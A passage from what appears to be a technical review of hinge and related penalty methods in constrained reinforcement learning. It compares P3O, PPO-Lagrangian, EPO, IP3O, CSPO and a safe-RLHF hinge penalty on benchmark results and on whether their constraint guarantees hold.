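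On AntCircle, P3O's reward was 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. The paper's text gives 24%, which is close to the gap divided by P3O's own reward. But PPO-Lagrangian left almost half of the budget unused, so the comparison reflects both how well each method learns the task and how close its multiplier lets its cost get to the limit. PointGather is a cleaner comparison because the two methods have nearly the same cost, and P3O's reward is 31% higher. P3O's average cost there is 0.51, slightly over the limit, but the confidence interval is ±0.10.

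The unused budget on AntCircle may be due more to how the multiplier was tuned than to multipliers in general. In the 2026 experiments of Belouadah and colleagues, which used a much lower starting multiplier and different tasks, PPO-Lagrangian came close to the cost limit of 25, with average costs of 24.3 on Ant, 24.6 on HalfCheetah and 24.1 on PointButton.

The 2022 paper also tested P3O on AntCircle with different cost limits, and its cost settled near each one. A fixed per-step weight would not respond to a change in the limit. In a navigation task with separate costs for hazards and pillars, a hinge on only one cost kept that cost under its limit and left the other uncontrolled, while hinges on both controlled both. These results support the hinge over a fixed weight but not over a learned one, because an adaptive multiplier could pass the same tests.

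### Stronger penalties far from the budget

The hinge's gradient is equally strong whether the policy is 1 over budget or 100 over. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gradient is too weak for severe violations and that the kink makes gradients inaccurate at the boundary. Its method, EPO, uses a linear penalty for small violations, a squared penalty for large ones, and an even blend of the two in between. The linear part avoids the excess over budget that a squared hinge alone would leave. The paper's exactness result covers only the purely linear case and correctly requires a weight strictly above the multiplier.

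In practice, EPO replaces the hinge inside this penalty with the smooth function log(1 + eˣ), which is positive even when x is negative, so the agent is also penalized for cost below the budget. This is consistent with Belouadah and colleagues' results on five locomotion tasks with a limit of 25, where EPO's average costs were between 10.9 and 19.2. On four navigation tasks, however, its average costs were between 24.2 and 25.2, so the smoothing is at most part of the reason the locomotion costs were so low.

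### IP3O: a reward for staying under budget

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the reward for lower cost deliberate. They argue that a penalty which starts only after a violation makes training unstable near the limit. Their method, IP3O, keeps P3O's general loss but replaces max(0, x) with a function called CELU:

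- x, when x is zero or more
- α·(e^(x/α) − 1), when x is negative

Below the budget, the slope is e^(x/α), which falls from 1 at the budget toward zero as the cost decreases. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to move slightly below the budget but almost none to move far below it. A smaller α makes the incentive fade sooner, and CELU becomes the hinge as α approaches zero.

This penalty is not exact. The policy settles where the weight times the slope equals λ*, which is at

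J_C = d − α·ln(κ/λ*)

for κ above λ*, as long as the multiplier stays the same over that range. For the robot with d = 7 and λ* = 1, the paper's weight of 20 and α = 0.5 give an expected cost of 5.5. With α = 0.1 the cost is 6.7. Unlike with the hinge, a larger weight makes the robot more cautious.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the solutions match those of the constrained problem for any weight κ at or above λ*. The proof requires κ·CELU(x) to be at least λ*·x when x is negative. Just below the budget, CELU(x) is almost equal to x, so the inequality fails whenever κ exceeds λ*. They concede in the appendix that the policy keeps updating after it reaches the budget, and that this limits the reward.

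A margin below the limit can still be useful when the estimate of J_C is noisy, and Hazra and colleagues had good reason to use one in their experiments. They trained for 2.5 million steps, a quarter of the length of the P3O experiments, and collected 5,000 steps per update. In navigation tasks with 1,000-step episodes, each estimate of J_C therefore used only five new episodes. A designer could also create a margin by lowering d in an ordinary hinge, which would make the margin's size explicit.

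In the IP3O paper's locomotion tests, P3O had lower returns than IP3O, which the paper attributes to the sharp change in gradient at the boundary. The paper presents these results as learning curves and does not test the explanation separately. The P3O baseline came from OmniSafe, so it may also have differed from IP3O in clipping and scaling. The most informative experiment about the hinge varies α within IP3O. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. Since a small α brings CELU close to the hinge, this suggests that a plain hinge would also have exceeded the limit often here.

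### CSPO: a correction scaled by the constraint's slope

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, combines an adaptive multiplier with a squared hinge. The multiplier has to build up over several updates before it can reverse a violation, but the squared hinge acts immediately.

The strength of the squared hinge depends on the slope of the constraint. If J_C changes steeply with the policy's parameters, a small step is enough to get back to the budget, and a large one overshoots. To first order, the shortest step back has length

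(J_C − d) / ‖∇J_C‖

where ‖∇J_C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. Belouadah and colleagues divide the squared hinge by ‖∇J_C‖², which makes its gradient equal to a chosen fraction of this step. They set the fraction to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. The plain hinge does the reverse: its push is κ·∇J_C, which is strongest where the cost is steepest.

They ran P3O with κ = 20. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, the results over five runs were:

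| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| P3O | 1,255 | 24.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 607 | 22.6 |

CSPO earned more reward than P3O at a much lower cost, so P3O's policy was not the best one within the budget. It did not maximize the hinge objective either, since CSPO's policy scores higher at any κ. P3O fell short on this task because of its training, not because of where the penalty puts the optimum. P3O earned twice the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, although PPO-Lagrangian's results varied widely between runs.

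CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when the fraction is zero, so comparing the two comes close to a controlled test of adding a squared hinge to an adaptive multiplier. CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs to get back within the cost limit on PointGoal, against 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 5.2 on Ant, against 14.0. It had fewer violations on PointGoal (66 against 112) but more on PointButton (104 against 83). The recovery times are decent evidence that an immediate correction speeds up recovery, but they do not test the plain hinge, because CSPO's multiplier continues to adapt.

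### A hinge for language models

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies the same penalty to language model training. It maximizes a helpfulness score minus a fixed weight times the hinge on average harmfulness. A separate classifier gives each response a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the average is taken over prompts and responses. Treating a whole response as one action removes the problems with discounting and with states from an old policy, but whether the penalty is active still depends on the average, which cannot be determined from a single response.

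According to the paper's theorem, if helpfulness scores lie between −R_max and R_max, a weight of R_max/ε keeps the average within ε of the limit. But the best penalized policy can gain up to 2·R_max in helpfulness by exceeding the limit, so the guaranteed bound is 2ε unless the scores can't be negative. Both bounds are weaker than exactness because they allow the average to exceed the limit.

Pandit and colleagues criticize Lagrangian training for guaranteeing safety only on average over training iterations. Their hinge penalty removes the averaging over iterations, but they acknowledge that it still enforces safety only in expectation, not for each response. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but the method also replaces the earlier approach's harmfulness model, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the hinge alone.

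### The missing comparison with a fixed weight

None of the papers on P3O, IP3O and CSPO compares a tuned per-step weight with a hinge on expected cost while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. Their baselines change the multiplier, the policy update or the shape of the penalty. The large study of fixed weights by Spoor and colleagues compares them with adaptive multipliers, not a hinge.

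PointGather happens to include a per-step penalty, because its reward already subtracts 1 for every bomb and each bomb also has a cost of 1. Plain PPO is therefore trained with a penalty of weight 1, and P3O adds the hinge to the same reward. Zhang and colleagues note that the built-in penalty deters plain PPO from collecting bombs to some extent, but that PPO still fails to meet the limit. A weight of 1 is therefore too small, but a larger weight, which the experiment did not try, might have met the limit.

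Testing this directly would take little new code. In OmniSafe's version of P3O, deleting the max(0, ·) around the cost loss leaves κ·mean(ρ·A_C) plus a constant, which is a per-step penalty with weight κ. Researchers could then train both versions over the same range of κ and several cost limits, and compare the rewards of policies with similar costs. In theory, policies trained with the hinge should have costs near the limit over a wide range of κ, while the cost of those trained with the fixed weight should fall as κ rises and may jump past the limit. Researchers would have to measure how much of this difference remains with noisy estimates and imperfect training.
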